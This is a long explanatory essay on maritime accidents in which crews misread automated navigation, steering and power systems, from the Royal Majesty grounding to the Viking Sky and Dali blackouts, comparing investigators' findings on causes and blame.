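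The Loran-C receiver was next to the GPS receiver and showed the correct position when the master checked it after the grounding. The second officer, who had the last watch, treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found Loran-C about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe because the ship was 14 miles southwest of its route by 17:00, according to Asaf Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, a book chapter on the design of the equipment. The NTSB did not explain the contradiction, but concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

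The BA buoy marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo about seven miles off, where and when he expected the buoy. The ship passed the object at 19:20, but glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. It was probably another buoy, AR, which marked a wreck 15 miles to the west-southwest of BA. The ship was off course by about the same distance and in about the same direction, so the echo from AR appeared exactly on the symbol for BA on the radar's electronic map, which was positioned by the GPS data. The chief officer did not tell the master or the second officer that he had never seen the buoy.

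The second officer took over at 20:00 and should have passed the next buoy in the lanes, BB, about an hour and a half later. He never saw it by eye or on radar, but when the master asked whether he had seen it, he said yes. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light to port. Soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. These were on radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the traffic lanes. A flashing red light then appeared on the port bow. The nearest such light on the chart marked Rose and Crown Shoal, where the ship later ran aground. Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, a sign of shallows. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them.

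The second officer had set the only radar in use to a six-mile range, and nobody had switched on the other one. Nantucket would have appeared on the screen at the 12-mile setting.

Officers normally set the Royal Majesty's depth alarm to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the ship. In harbour they set it to zero so that it wouldn't sound constantly, and on this voyage nobody changed it back. Set to three metres, it might have given the second officer as much as 40 minutes' warning. He could also have displayed the depth on his console by pressing a button.

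At about 22:20 the ship swerved and leaned. The second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar at a range of 12 miles, saw Nantucket, checked the chart and ordered hard right rudder. The ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

### Why the master's checks failed

The master took care to supervise the bridge. He telephoned or visited it at least six times in the six hours before the grounding, but each check relied on the same GPS receiver.

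| Time | What the master did | Why it could not reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| 16:45 | Phoned to ask when BA would appear | The chief officer's estimate relied on the GPS position |
| 17:30 | Looked at the paper chart and the radar map | Both used positions from the GPS receiver |
| 19:30 | Phoned to ask whether the ship had passed BA | The chief officer had identified an echo by its place on the radar map |
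| After 20:30 | Looked at the chart and the radar map | Same source; nobody mentioned the lights |
| 21:45 | Phoned to ask about BB | The second officer trusted the GPS and said he had seen it |
| 22:00 | Looked at the chart and the radar map, and asked about BB again | Same source, same answer |

Asking about the buoys was the best of these checks, because an officer can identify a buoy by eye, without electronics. The master asked whether his officers had seen the buoys, but not how they had identified them. The NTSB concluded that the second officer had "grossly misled" him. It also faulted the master for never comparing the GPS with Loran-C or asking anyone else to do so. Company instructions required a position check at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how to make one. The hourly fixes on paper looked like an independent record but were copied from the receiver's display.

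### The probable cause and who received recommendations

Over-reliance was only the first part of the probable cause. The NTSB named four things together:

- the watch officers' over-reliance on the automated features of the integrated bridge system;
- the failure of the owner, Majesty Cruise Line, to make sure that its officers had adequate training in those features and in what they meant for bridge resource management, the way a bridge team shares its work and information;
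- deficiencies in the design and implementation of the system and in the procedures for operating it;
- the second officer's failure to act after several cues that the ship was off course.

It also listed as contributing factors the inadequate international standards for training officers on such ships and for designing, installing and testing the systems.

The evidence against Majesty Cruise Line was strong. It had hired the second officer on 1 May and trained him on the job for three weeks, with no set curriculum or exam. He began standing watches alone on 21 May, less than three weeks before the accident. The company had not bought the classroom and simulator courses that STN Atlas sold, and no international rule required it to. An officer who learns by watching colleagues use a working system rarely sees it fail. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator overseeing a faultless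 system might lose interest.

The NTSB issued 28 new recommendations, which were requests and not orders.

| Recipient | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Majesty Cruise Line | Train officers formally, check positions against more than one source, review officers' performance, secure the cables |
| U.S. Coast Guard | Propose IMO standards for training, system design and independent inspection; examine systems and crews on foreign passenger ships; continue research on automation |
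| STN Atlas | Compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew to differences; urge customers to analyse how their complete installation could fail |
| Raytheon | Label dead-reckoning data clearly; fit alarms that continue until someone silences them |
| National Marine Electronics Association, which wrote the data standard | Add a way to indicate dead reckoning; promote continuous alarms |
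| International Electrotechnical Commission, which kept a parallel standard | Make the same change to its own standard |
| International Council of Cruise Lines | Urge members to improve training, watchkeeping, cabling and equipment |
| International Chamber of Shipping and INTERTANKO, a tanker owners' association | Urge members to fit continuous alarms and compare position receivers |

It also repeated two earlier recommendations to the Coast Guard on bridge resource management training. By the time the report came out, STN Atlas had begun changing its systems so that they would not work with receivers capable of dead reckoning.

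### The voyage as the crew saw it

Lützhöft and Dekker reexamined the voyage in 2002, asking why each decision had made sense to the person making it, whereas the NTSB had asked why the officers missed so many chances to discover the error. They assumed local rationality, the principle that people generally act reasonably given what they know, what they are trying to do and how much attention they have.

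At 12:52 the officers had just dropped off the harbour pilot and were busy with the departure, so a one-second chirp in another part of the bridge could easily go unheard. Afterwards the ship kept its heading and speed, as it was supposed to. In February the company had moved the GPS antenna to stop the chopping, and this had largely worked. During chopping the radar map had jumped about and the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded. The officers had therefore learned to take a steady map and a silent alarm as signs of a good position, but a broken cable produced both as well.

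The second officer's behaviour is also easier to understand on this reading. He took over from a man with more than 20 years at sea, who told him the ship was in the traffic lane. He set the radar to a six-mile range because a closer view normally makes nearby dangers easier to see. He may have thought the lookouts reported everything indiscriminately. The master came to the bridge, studied the chart and left satisfied, which the second officer could take as confirmation. When the BB buoy did not appear, he thought it was missing or the radar had failed to pick it up, since everything else indicated that the ship was on course.

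From this, Lützhöft and Dekker argued that automation changes the nature of the work and does not simply replace human effort with machine effort. For example, an officer on the *Royal Majesty* still marked the hourly fix on the chart in pencil, but no longer took a bearing or a star sight to get it. Lützhöft and Dekker wanted designers to make automated systems better "team players", with displays that draw attention to changes, show where the ship is heading and let an officer spot something abnormal at a glance.

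### Where the two readings conflict

The main disagreement is over whether the second officer had any warnings. The NTSB thought the missing buoy should have worried him, and the red lights even more. Lützhöft and Dekker argued that he had none, because nothing that happened looked like a warning to him. They accused the NTSB of citing research on how automation shapes behaviour and then blaming the crew for not trying hard enough.

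That criticism is only partly fair. Sixteen of the 28 new recommendations concerned the design, alarms, data standards or approval of equipment. The NTSB also concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had been properly integrated with the people using it. It even reasoned as the two researchers did when it considered a radio call, though not when it considered the lights. At 20:42 the crew of a fishing boat noticed a cruise ship where none normally went and tried to call it by radio. The NTSB thought it reasonable for the second officer not to respond, because the call did not sound urgent and the position given was about 17 miles from where he believed he was.

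The crew's point of view explains some of the missed cues much better than others. It is convincing on the unheard chirp and the misidentified BA buoy, but less so on the missed disagreement between the GPS and Loran-C positions. Lützhöft and Dekker argued that comparing two sets of coordinates without plotting them is hard mental work. But Jim Austin, a former naval navigator, calculated in Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* that the two receivers' longitudes would have ended up about 25 minutes of arc apart. The difference would have been obvious long before that to anyone who read both screens.

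Lützhöft and Dekker's account is weakest on the BB buoy. They suggested that for the second officer, saying he had passed the buoy may have meant much the same as saying he had reached its position. That is possible, but he told the master that he had seen it, and the master's posted instructions listed a missing navigation mark as a reason to call him. They also left out the depth alarm, which somebody forgot to reset, a mistake that can be explained without a theory of perception.

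Austin criticised the NTSB from the opposite direction, arguing that it had concentrated on automation almost to the exclusion of basic seamanship. He thought that plotting Loran-C positions, watching the depth or using a longer radar range would each have shown the officers that something was wrong. He was probably right about that. But four experienced officers, including the master, had neglected the same cross-check between receivers, which suggests that the problem lay more in how the ship was normally run than in one bad watch.

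Both the NTSB and its academic critics accepted that the officers were qualified and rested, that their training was poor, that the displays hid the change of mode, and that years of reliable service had made checking seem unnecessary. The officers could still have controlled the outcome, but most of the signs that they needed to intervene were weak, ambiguous or in another part of the bridge.

The two readings differ on blame. The NTSB attributed responsibility to the bridge crew, the company, the manufacturers and the bodies that set standards, and singled out the second officer in particular. Lützhöft and Dekker gave reasons not to blame him and proposed better design as the remedy, but they did not discuss who should answer for the grounding. Explaining why the officer's actions made sense to him does not settle that question, since he could have acted understandably and still failed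 in his duty.

The second officer was the first to face consequences. Majesty Cruise Line released him after the accident, and he was no longer available in the United States. The company's spokesperson later suggested that he might have been the unidentified person who interrupted the fishermen's radio conversation and asked them to change channels, but the NTSB could not confirm this.

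## Later investigations of crews misled by their navigation systems

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* were wrong about their ship's position, but in five accidents between 2006 and 2024, the crews had a correct position on their screens and misunderstood the equipment's settings, its alarms, or which set of controls was working. Two of the accidents were groundings of ships navigating on ECDIS, and in the other three the crew misjudged what the steering was doing.

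### The second officer of the Crown Princess

The cruise ship *Crown Princess* had been in service for about a month when it left Port Canaveral, Florida, for New York on 18 July 2006. In his retelling, Strauch emphasizes what the second officer did not know, but the official record also shows that he had little time.

An integrated navigation system was steering the ship. The NTSB's *M/V Crown Princess Engineering Factors* describes its "rudder economy" setting, which trades course-keeping accuracy against rudder movement, and its "rudder limit" setting, which caps the rudder's movement and triggers an alarm when the system reaches the cap. According to Soundings' *Passengers describe a day of terror in report on the Crown Princess*, the ship was travelling at 20 knots, close to full speed, over relatively shallow water, and its heading began to wander. The captain and his deputy then made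 the changes that Strauch describes, but left rudder economy on an unsuitable setting that was making the swings worse.

They left the bridge at 15:22, as the swings resumed after a turn. At 15:24 the second officer saw the ship turning to port faster than he expected. He switched to manual steering, which he had never done before, according to Professional Mariner's *Sharp heeling of cruise ship caused by steering mistake, NTSB says*. He turned the wheel first to port, which tightened the turn, and then back and forth several times. The ship reached its steepest lean by 15:25. The accident injured 298 people, 14 of them seriously.

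The NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008) gives the second officer's wheel commands as the probable cause. It lists the senior officers' navigation system settings, their failure to steady the ship before leaving the bridge, and poor training in integrated navigation systems as contributing causes. Within a week of the accident, the company's president had blamed "human error" and announced personnel changes, according to Professional Mariner's *Sharp roll by new cruise ship injures over 200 passengers*. The company did not discipline the captain, who was off the bridge at the time, though the NTSB later counted his leaving it among the causes.

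### How the safety contour works

An electronic chart shows depth with contours, lines joining points of equal depth. An officer using ECDIS picks one of these as the safety contour, the boundary between water the ship may enter and water it should avoid. The screen shades the two sides differently, and an alarm should sound when the ship is about to cross the safety contour.

The officer works out the value from the ship's draught, which is how deep the hull sits, plus a clearance. The MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014) gives the formula that the tanker *Ovit*'s managers had laid down. The ship drew 7.9 metres, and the formula allowed 1 metre for squat, the extra depth to which a moving ship sinks in shallow water. It then added half as much again as a margin:

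(7.9 + 1) × 1.5 = 13.35 metres

The chart had no contour at 13.35 metres, so ECDIS would have used the next deeper one, at 20 metres. Water 15 metres deep would then appear unsafe although the *Ovit* could cross it, and an officer who wanted to go there would have to check the individual depths.

Setting the safety contour much deeper than the calculated value defeats its purpose. The factory setting on the *Ovit*'s ECDIS was 30 metres. Ships in shallow seas routinely cross the 30-metre line, so the shading meant to mark a dangerous sandbank also covers a lot of harmless water. Setting the value too shallow is worse, because ECDIS can then show water as safe where the ship would run aground. The bulk carrier *CSL Thames*, which ran aground off Scotland in 2011, also had a safety contour that did not suit its voyage. MAIB (2022) found that nobody on the bridge had recognised this or questioned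 why the alarm made no sound.

The alarm also depends on a second setting, which controls how far ahead the system checks. Some makers call this a watch vector and others a guard zone. An officer defines it by a time and an angle across the bow. On the *Ovit* these were 15 minutes and 50 degrees, which at 12 knots covered a cone reaching three miles ahead.

### CFL Performer on Haisborough Sand

In May 2008, the *CFL Performer*, a Dutch ship taking bauxite from Suriname to Grimsby, hit Haisborough Sand, a shallow bank near the Norfolk coast, and stuck there. The evening before, the master wanted to arrive an hour earlier to catch the high tide, so the chief officer drew a new route on the ECDIS in about five minutes and looked along each leg for dangers. The route crossed the sand, where the chart showed less than two metres of water in places, although the ship drew about six metres.

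According to the MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of CFL Performer* (2008), the ship's ECDIS had a page that listed the hazards along a route, but none of the officers knew how to use it. The route's name stayed red on the screen, which meant that the route crossed the safety contour or another danger, but the system did not prevent the officers from following it. The safety contour was set at 30 metres, and its alarm could not sound because nobody had set a watch vector.

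The second officer, on watch the next afternoon, believed that the ship was safe within 185 metres of the planned track and that an alarm would sound if it strayed farther, so he spent much of the watch on paperwork for coming audits. Shortly after 16:15 the master felt unusual vibrations in his cabin and phoned to have the depth checked. The second officer looked at the ECDIS and reported no cause for concern. The echo sounder, which would have measured the depth directly, was off. As on the *Royal Majesty*, the master had sensibly asked for a check, but the answer came from the system that had misled his officer. At 16:19 the ship stopped. The second officer enlarged the chart and saw that they were on the sand. About 15 minutes later the master backed the ship off, and it was undamaged.

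The MAIB found that the officers had "operated the system in a very basic and inherently dangerous manner", but it attributed this to companies and regulators. A service agent had trained the ship's original officers in two sessions of four to five hours. Nobody trained their replacements, who had a manual of more than 600 pages. The ship's safety management system did not mention ECDIS. International rules did not require ECDIS training, and the MAIB urged Britain to support a proposal to add it to the STCW Code.

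In 2016, after that training had become compulsory, the cargo ship *Muros* ran aground on the same sandbank. MAIB (2017) found that the ship's second officer had changed the route less than three hours earlier without the master's approval and had ignored the hazards that the route check listed.

### Ovit on the Varne Bank

The grounding of the *Ovit* is a better test of whether training prevents such accidents, because all of the ship's deck officers had taken a general ECDIS course and a course on the ship's model. On 18 September 2013 the tanker, carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Italy, ran onto the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait.

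The third officer, on his first contract as an officer, had planned the route straight over the bank. Nobody supervised him, and the master did not check his work. The ECDIS route check listed the risk of grounding there. The words "no alarms" appeared lower on the same page, but they referred to data from the ship's sensors. When investigators later showed the officers the page, the officers took it to mean that the route was clear.

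The MAIB then found one warning after another that could not have worked:

- The ECDIS made no sound, because its audio output had not been configured. This may have been so since the ship was built in 2011. The officers knew and had not reported it.
- The safety contour was at the factory setting of 30 metres, so crossing it meant little.
- Someone had set the guard zone never to display dangers. This almost certainly switched off the safety contour alarm too, which international standards do not allow.
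- The permitted distance off track was zero, so that warning was on almost all the time.
- The screen was using a chart at a scale of 1:350,000, although one at 1:45,000 was on board. Vertical bars across the display signalled this, but the chief officer did not know what they meant.

The chief officer had the watch, with a cadet as lookout. He compared the ship's position only with the planned track. The lights of the buoys marking the bank were visible from five miles away, about 25 minutes before the grounding. The cadet saw flashing lights but did not identify or report them.

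The chief officer did not notice when the ship stopped at 04:34. An engine alarm sounded three minutes later and he concluded that the engines had failed. He told the coastguard by radio that he had about 10 metres of water under the keel. At 04:53 he enlarged the chart and realised that the ship had been aground for 19 minutes.

At 04:11 an alarm had also sounded on land, at Dover Coastguard, because the *Ovit* was heading for the bank. An unqualified trainee, busy on the radio with another ship, selected "authorise", which cancelled the alarm permanently. The two fully qualified officers were on a meal break. The MAIB thought a radio warning at that moment would probably have prevented the grounding.

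The investigators faulted the officers for their watchkeeping, the master for weak leadership, the coastguard for short staffing and poor supervision, and the manufacturer for a confusing display. They did not fault the company's written procedures, which were thorough but which the crew had not followed. The master had learned little from his training because he found it embarrassing to ask questions in a class with junior officers. Ten days before the grounding, an inspector for the oil industry's ship-vetting scheme had noted that the crew held ECDIS certificates and had a well-prepared passage plan. This is good evidence that a certificate can be a poor guide to whether an officer can use the equipment, though one ship is not enough to establish how common the problem is.

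None of this settled who was liable. Under British regulations, courts cannot use an MAIB report to apportion blame.

### Which console had the steering

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The destroyer's crew operated the steering and throttles through touchscreens and could transfer control of either from one console to another. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* notes that this made accidental transfers possible.

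A sailor was moving control of the engines from the helm to the console beside it, the lee helm, and moved the steering as well. The helmsman could not steer and reported a loss of steering. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* records that the steering worked throughout, but from the lee helm. The system was in backup manual mode, which removes a safeguard and lets one console take the steering from another without any action at the other console.

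Nothing mechanical had failed, but the crew's responses made things worse. The two throttles were no longer matched, so one propeller shaft turned faster than the other and pushed the ship to port. Sailors in a compartment at the stern then took over the steering. Their station was already set to 33 degrees left rudder, according to the US Navy's Naval Safety Command, and the rudder swung hard left when they took control. According to GlobalSpec, the collision came about three minutes after the reported loss of steering.

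The NTSB gave the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It listed the crew's confusion and the use of backup manual mode as contributing causes. It did not list the design of the touchscreens as a cause, but a separate finding, reprinted by PassageMaker, was that the design made the errors more likely. According to gCaptain, the destroyer's bridge system had run for years without a major accident because sailors had found ways to make do with it.

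The Navy disciplined people before it changed the equipment. Within days of the collision, it dismissed the commander of the Seventh Fleet, to which the destroyer belonged. In May 2018 the ship's commanding officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty and received a reprimand and a loss of pay. A chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering console also pleaded guilty and lost a rank. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, which sailors had asked for after the collision. A pair of levers lets sailors see at a glance whether the engines match, but does not by itself show which console has the steering, and confusion about that started the accident.

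### Full astern and gaining speed

The New Zealand navy's survey and diving ship *Manawanui* ran onto a reef off the Samoan island of Upolu on 5 October 2024 while mapping the seabed. It caught fire and sank the next day. All 75 people on board survived.

Two azimuth thrusters, propellers on pods that rotate to push in any direction, drove and steered the ship. While the autopilot was on, the crew could not turn them with the bridge controls. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the last minutes from the ship's voyage recorder.

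| Time | What happened on the bridge | What the ship did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The officer of the watch turned towards the reef, as part of the survey pattern | Took up a heading of 340 degrees |
| About 18:13:08 | Someone engaged the autopilot | Held 340 degrees |
| 18:14:47 | The officer moved the controls to turn away to starboard | Held 340 degrees |
| 18:15:20 | An ECDIS alarm began to sound, and nobody mentioned it | Held 340 degrees |
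| 18:15:57 | The officer told his supervisor he had "no steering to starboard" | Held 340 degrees |
| 18:16:43 | The officer ordered the thrusters astern at 80 per cent power | Kept going ahead |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer arrived and heard that the ship was not stopping | Gained speed |
| 18:17:59 | | Struck the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | Someone disengaged the autopilot | Responded to the controls again |

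The extra power reached the thrusters but the order to reverse did not, so the ship sped up when the crew tried to stop it. The officer and his supervisor believed that the thrusters had failed. The navy's drill for a thruster failure begins with switching from autopilot to hand control. If they had followed it, they would have fixed the actual problem, which was that the autopilot was still on. They had been discussing breakdown drills less than five minutes before the ship struck.

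The New Zealand Defence Force inquiry found that the direct cause was a series of human errors. The crew steered towards land, did not realise that the autopilot was still on, and failed to follow the drill. The inquiry also listed twelve contributing factors. It decided against looking for a single "root cause", because that would have focused attention on one or two causes in a complex system. The commanding officer and the supervisor both lacked the navy's required endorsement for that ship. The officer of the watch had one, but the inquiry found that he had not been eligible for it because he had not completed the thruster courses. The ship had reported 20 personnel deficiencies in a crew of 45. The inquiry found no evidence that the navy had ever approved the ship for survey work.

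When the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) came out, the head of the navy spoke of a gap between "work as imagined and work as done".

The inquiry could not find anyone guilty, but it recommended that the navy consider investigating possible offences. On 2 March 2026 the New Zealand Defence Force's *Charges laid in relation to the loss of HMNZS Manawanui* (2026) announced that three officers would face a court martial. One is charged with negligently causing the loss of the ship and another with negligently permitting it. The third is charged with negligently permitting the loss, or alternatively with failing to perform a duty, and also faces a separate charge of failing to perform a duty. The announcement withheld their names and positions, and the trial had no date. All of the charges are against individuals,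 although most of the twelve factors concern how the navy trained the crew and how it staffed and approved the ship.

### What the five cases have in common

| | Relied on a single source | Hidden mode or setting | Disabled alarm | Untrained crew | Lone watchkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Crown Princess* | No | Yes, steering settings the second officer did not know | Partly: the senior officers raised the limit that triggered it | Yes | No |
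| *CFL Performer* | Yes, ECDIS | Yes, no watch vector | Yes, through that setting | Yes | Apparently, in daylight |
| *Ovit* | Yes, ECDIS | Yes, guard zone and contour | Yes | Trained, but unable to use the system | No |
| *John S. McCain* | No | Yes, which console had the steering | No, but the backup mode removed a safeguard | Yes | No |
| *Manawanui* | No | Yes, autopilot on | No, an alarm sounded and nobody responded | Yes, in part | No |

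All five accidents in the table involved a hidden mode or setting and weak training, but only one involved a lone watchkeeper. On the *Manawanui*, the officer of the watch had a supervisor beside him and several other people on the bridge, and none of them said that the autopilot was on until ten minutes after the grounding. A second person helps only if that person knows something the first does not, or asks questions. This is still a weak argument for smaller crews, because five accidents cannot show how often an extra person on the bridge prevented one.

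The investigators also had no record of the voyages that went well. The *Ovit* had passed through the Dover Strait three times in the previous three months, and nobody had reason to check whether the officers had used the ECDIS in the same way on those trips.

Hindsight may also explain some of the harsher wording. The MAIB wrote of the *Ovit* master's "astounding level of complacency" because he stayed in his cabin when the chief officer phoned. That criticism is fair even without hindsight, since he had just heard that his ship had no propulsion in one of the world's busiest straits. The lights that the cadet saw are a harder case, because they were a few among many on that coast.

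Investigators have assigned different causes to similar accidents. On both the *McCain* and the *Manawanui*, the crew wrongly believed they had lost control of the ship, and had about three minutes to discover that the controls were working. The NTSB named the US Navy's inadequate oversight as the probable cause of the *McCain* accident. The New Zealand inquiry named errors on the bridge as the direct cause of the *Manawanui* accident, and did not include the design of the controls among its twelve contributing factors. In the earlier *Crown Princess* case, the NTSB had listed the second officer's wheel commands first and training last. Counts of "human error" across such reports therefore partly reflect the habits of investigators.

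The record of what the crews saw is also poor. Someone had deleted the *CFL Performer*'s route before the investigators examined the ECDIS, and its voyage log was later reset. The MAIB could recover only one position from the *Ovit*'s ECDIS for the night of the grounding. Divers brought up the hard drives from the *Manawanui*'s chart system, but specialists could not extract usable data in time for the inquiry.

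### Whether people should be watching at all

In 2008, after the *CFL Performer* grounding, the MAIB said that officers must remain vigilant whatever electronic aids they have. By 2025 it was less confident that they could. Its annual report for 2024, published on 17 July (MAIB, 2025), called for a fundamental reassessment of human watchkeeping. *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025), published by the Nautilus Federation, a group of seafarers' unions, quotes the MAIB's remark that "humans do not make good monitors". The MAIB added that officers are often reluctant to use the alerts that would warn them of trouble, and said it would look into why. The *Ovit* case suggests one reason, which is that crews learn to do without an alarm that sounds in harmless conditions.

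This was close to the point Bainbridge made in 1983, now made by an agency that had spent years asking watchkeepers to try harder. The agency expressed concern but did not propose a replacement for the present watch. All at Sea's *MAIB Publishes Annual Report 2024* quotes the chief inspector, Andrew Moll, as saying that serious collisions and groundings of merchant ships "show no sign of reducing". The Nautilus Federation's *MAIB 2025 data shows persistent risk of accidents* reports that the MAIB recorded 1,521 occurrences of all kinds in 2025, against 1,510 in 2024, but these totals do not settle whether he was right because they do not separate watchkeeping failures from other occurrences.

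The annual report mentioned the container ship *Solong*'s collision with an anchored tanker and the collision of the cargo ships *Verity* and *Polesie* in the German Bight before dawn on 24 October 2023. The *Verity* sank within minutes, and five of its seven crew died. The MAIB published its final report on the *Verity* and *Polesie* collision in February 2026, and *Fatal German Bight Ship Collision Was 'Wholly Avoidable,' MAIB Says* (Schuler, 2026) summarises it.

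The *Verity* had to give way and had room to do so. Both officers let the ships approach on courses that would never have left more than half a nautical mile between them. They made only small course changes on the autopilot, too slight for those on the other ship or the traffic controllers ashore to see what either officer meant to do. At 04:52:55, about two minutes before the collision, the *Polesie* could still have turned hard away, but its officer kept making small adjustments on the autopilot instead of steering by hand.

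The case fits the MAIB's call for a rethink only loosely. Unlike the crew of the *Manawanui*, neither officer seems to have been mistaken about the equipment. The autopilot may have contributed by making a small correction the easiest thing to do when a large one was needed, but this is uncertain because the *Verity*'s officer of the watch died and the ship carried no voyage recorder. The MAIB blamed the conduct of both watches. It asked the two operators to remind their officers of the basics of watchkeeping and collision avoidance, and found no reason to change the collision rules, which it said "were simply not followed".

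## Investigations of engine-room and power failures on automated ships

When an engine or the power supply fails, the crew generally knows within seconds because the engine stops or the lights go out, unlike crews misled by their navigation equipment, who usually did not know that anything was wrong. The crew then has to find the cause and restore power before the ship drifts into danger.

### An early study of 300 ships

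The National Academies' *Manning of Merchant Vessels in Northwest Europe and Japan*, written in the 1980s, cites an early study of 300 ships with unattended engine rooms. After a breaking-in period, each ship averaged one alarm every five days (about 73 a year) and one fault every ten. Some of the alarms came during the day, when engineers were working in the engine room anyway.

The National Academies took this as proof that ships could run with nobody in the engine room, but did not name the study or give its years, the length of the breaking-in period or the seriousness of the faults. The figures are moderate evidence that machinery seldom needed crew intervention after the breaking-in period. They don't show how well crews handled a rare, severe failure.

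Alarms can be far more frequent on a modern ship. The cruise ship *Viking Sky* registered about 200 in its control room in the eight hours before noon on 23 March 2019, as many as one of the 300 ships would have had in nearly three years. The comparison is rough because a cruise ship has much more equipment to monitor and the *Viking Sky* was in heavy weather. Of the alarms, 88 were tank warnings that came and went within two minutes, probably because of a brief disturbance at a shared sensor.

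### Viking Sky, 2019

In March 2019, the *Viking Sky* lost all main power in a storm off Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast, with 1,374 people on board. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority reconstructed the accident in *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024).

Electric motors drove the ship, and four diesel generators powered the motors, the steering and everything else. If a generator's lubricating oil pressure fell, a controller raised an alarm and shifted load to the other generators. If the pressure became critically low, the controller stopped that generator's engine after four seconds to protect it from damage. A separate system could restore power after a blackout by starting a standby generator, but none was available because one generator had a broken turbocharger and the other three were already running.

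Pipes drew oil from a tank under each engine. The oil levels were low, and the pipes sucked in air as the ship rolled.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:02 to 09:04 | Four low-level alarms sounded for generator 4's oil tank. The engineers on watch acknowledged them, and each cleared within a minute. |
| Morning | A crew member measured the tanks by hand. The engineers considered the levels normal and added no oil. |
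| 13:17 | The crew logged the heavy-weather checklist as complete. One item was to optimise the oil levels. |
| 13:37 | Generator 4's oil pressure fell and it began to shed load. The engineer on watch acknowledged the alarms. |
| 13:45 | Generators 4 and 2 stopped. |
| 13:56 | The engineers restarted generator 2. |
| 13:58 | Generators 1 and 2 stopped, and the ship blacked out. |
| 14:12 | The engineers began pumping oil into the tanks. |
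| 14:22 | They reconnected generator 2. |
| 14:37 | Both propulsion motors were working. The ship was within its own length of running aground. |

About 1,000 alarms registered in the first ten seconds of the blackout. The system gave them all the same priority, including those for an oil-pressure shutdown and an open refrigerator door. The engineers took about 14 minutes to begin adding oil. Then they had to reset the shutdown alarm at the engine, start the engine there and reset the alarm again in the control room. Several attempts failed because the engineers did these steps in the wrong order. They had practised blackouts, but never one without a standby generator.

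The master had broadcast a Mayday at 14:00 and dropped both anchors, but they did not hold. The first helicopter arrived at 15:03 and the first tug at about 17:05, both too late to have prevented a grounding. Nineteen passengers were hurt, most of them when a wave broke a door into the restaurant where they had assembled.

The low oil levels were a long-standing problem. In 2016, engineers on a sister ship asked the engine maker, MAN, how much oil the tanks should hold. MAN referred them to the shipyard, which had designed the tanks. The ship's manager, Wilhelmsen Ship Management, knew about the exchange but issued no guidance until after the accident. Engineers could change the alarm settings without any record of who had done so or why. The company also had an incentive to keep levels low, because if water leaked into a tank, the crew might have to discard all the oil in it.

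The automatic gauges often disagreed with measurements taken by hand, so the engineers stopped trusting the gauges and the alarms that depended on them. They sensibly took more measurements by hand, but nobody on board knew the minimum level. On the morning of the accident each tank in use held about three cubic metres. Later that day the crew added between 3.2 and 4.4 cubic metres to each.

The NSIA also traced the accident to the design of the tanks. International rules require engines to keep working when a ship rolls 22.5 degrees and pitches 7.5 degrees at once. The yard, Fincantieri, had checked the tanks only for a steady lean of 15 degrees with a slight tilt fore and aft, and the classification society, Lloyd's Register, had approved the tanks. At the first shutdown the ship was rolling about 10 degrees and pitching about one. Simulations indicated that the accident would probably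 not have happened if the tanks had been filled to MAN's highest recommended level.

According to the NSIA, the ship should not have left its previous port, Tromsø, because with a broken generator it no longer met the rules on spare power for large passenger ships. Wilhelmsen's office knew about the generator and the forecast but did not tell the crew to stay in port. No senior officer on board reported having considered staying.

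The evidence that low oil levels caused the blackout is strong, because alarm logs, tank measurements and simulations all agree. Why the levels fell is less certain, because the explanation relies partly on the engineers' memories. The NSIA is not allowed to apportion blame, and wrote that simply blaming the operators would be a mistake. It sent 14 recommendations to the organisations involved. The Norwegian Maritime Authority, the flag state's regulator, accepted in its *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* that several findings needed action, but declined to endorse some of the conclusions and recommendations.

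Wilhelmsen has since set minimum oil levels, put blackout alarms on a separate screen and begun holding drills at least twice a year in recovering from a blackout without a standby generator.

### Dali, 2024

At 01:25 on 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* was leaving Baltimore when most of its lights went out and its steering failed. Four minutes and nine seconds later it hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six of the seven highway workers repairing it. Replacing the bridge is expected to cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion.

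The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traced the first blackout to one signal wire. The ship's generators produced high-voltage electricity, and a transformer reduced the voltage for the lights, steering and most pumps. The circuit breaker between the high-voltage supply and the transformer stayed closed only while a small current reached it through the wire. When the ship was built, a technician had put the wire's label too close to its tip, so the wire did not fit fully into its socket. Marks on the wire's end showed that it had slipped out of its clamp, but the NTSB could not determine whether this happened before the blackout or at that moment. When the wire lost contact, the breaker opened as if an engineer had switched it off, so the control system gave no warning.

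The ship had several automatic ways to recover, and most of them were slow or out of use.

| Equipment | What it was designed to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Second transformer | Take over in about 10 seconds if the breakers were in automatic mode | The breakers were in manual mode. The electrician restored power after 58 seconds. |
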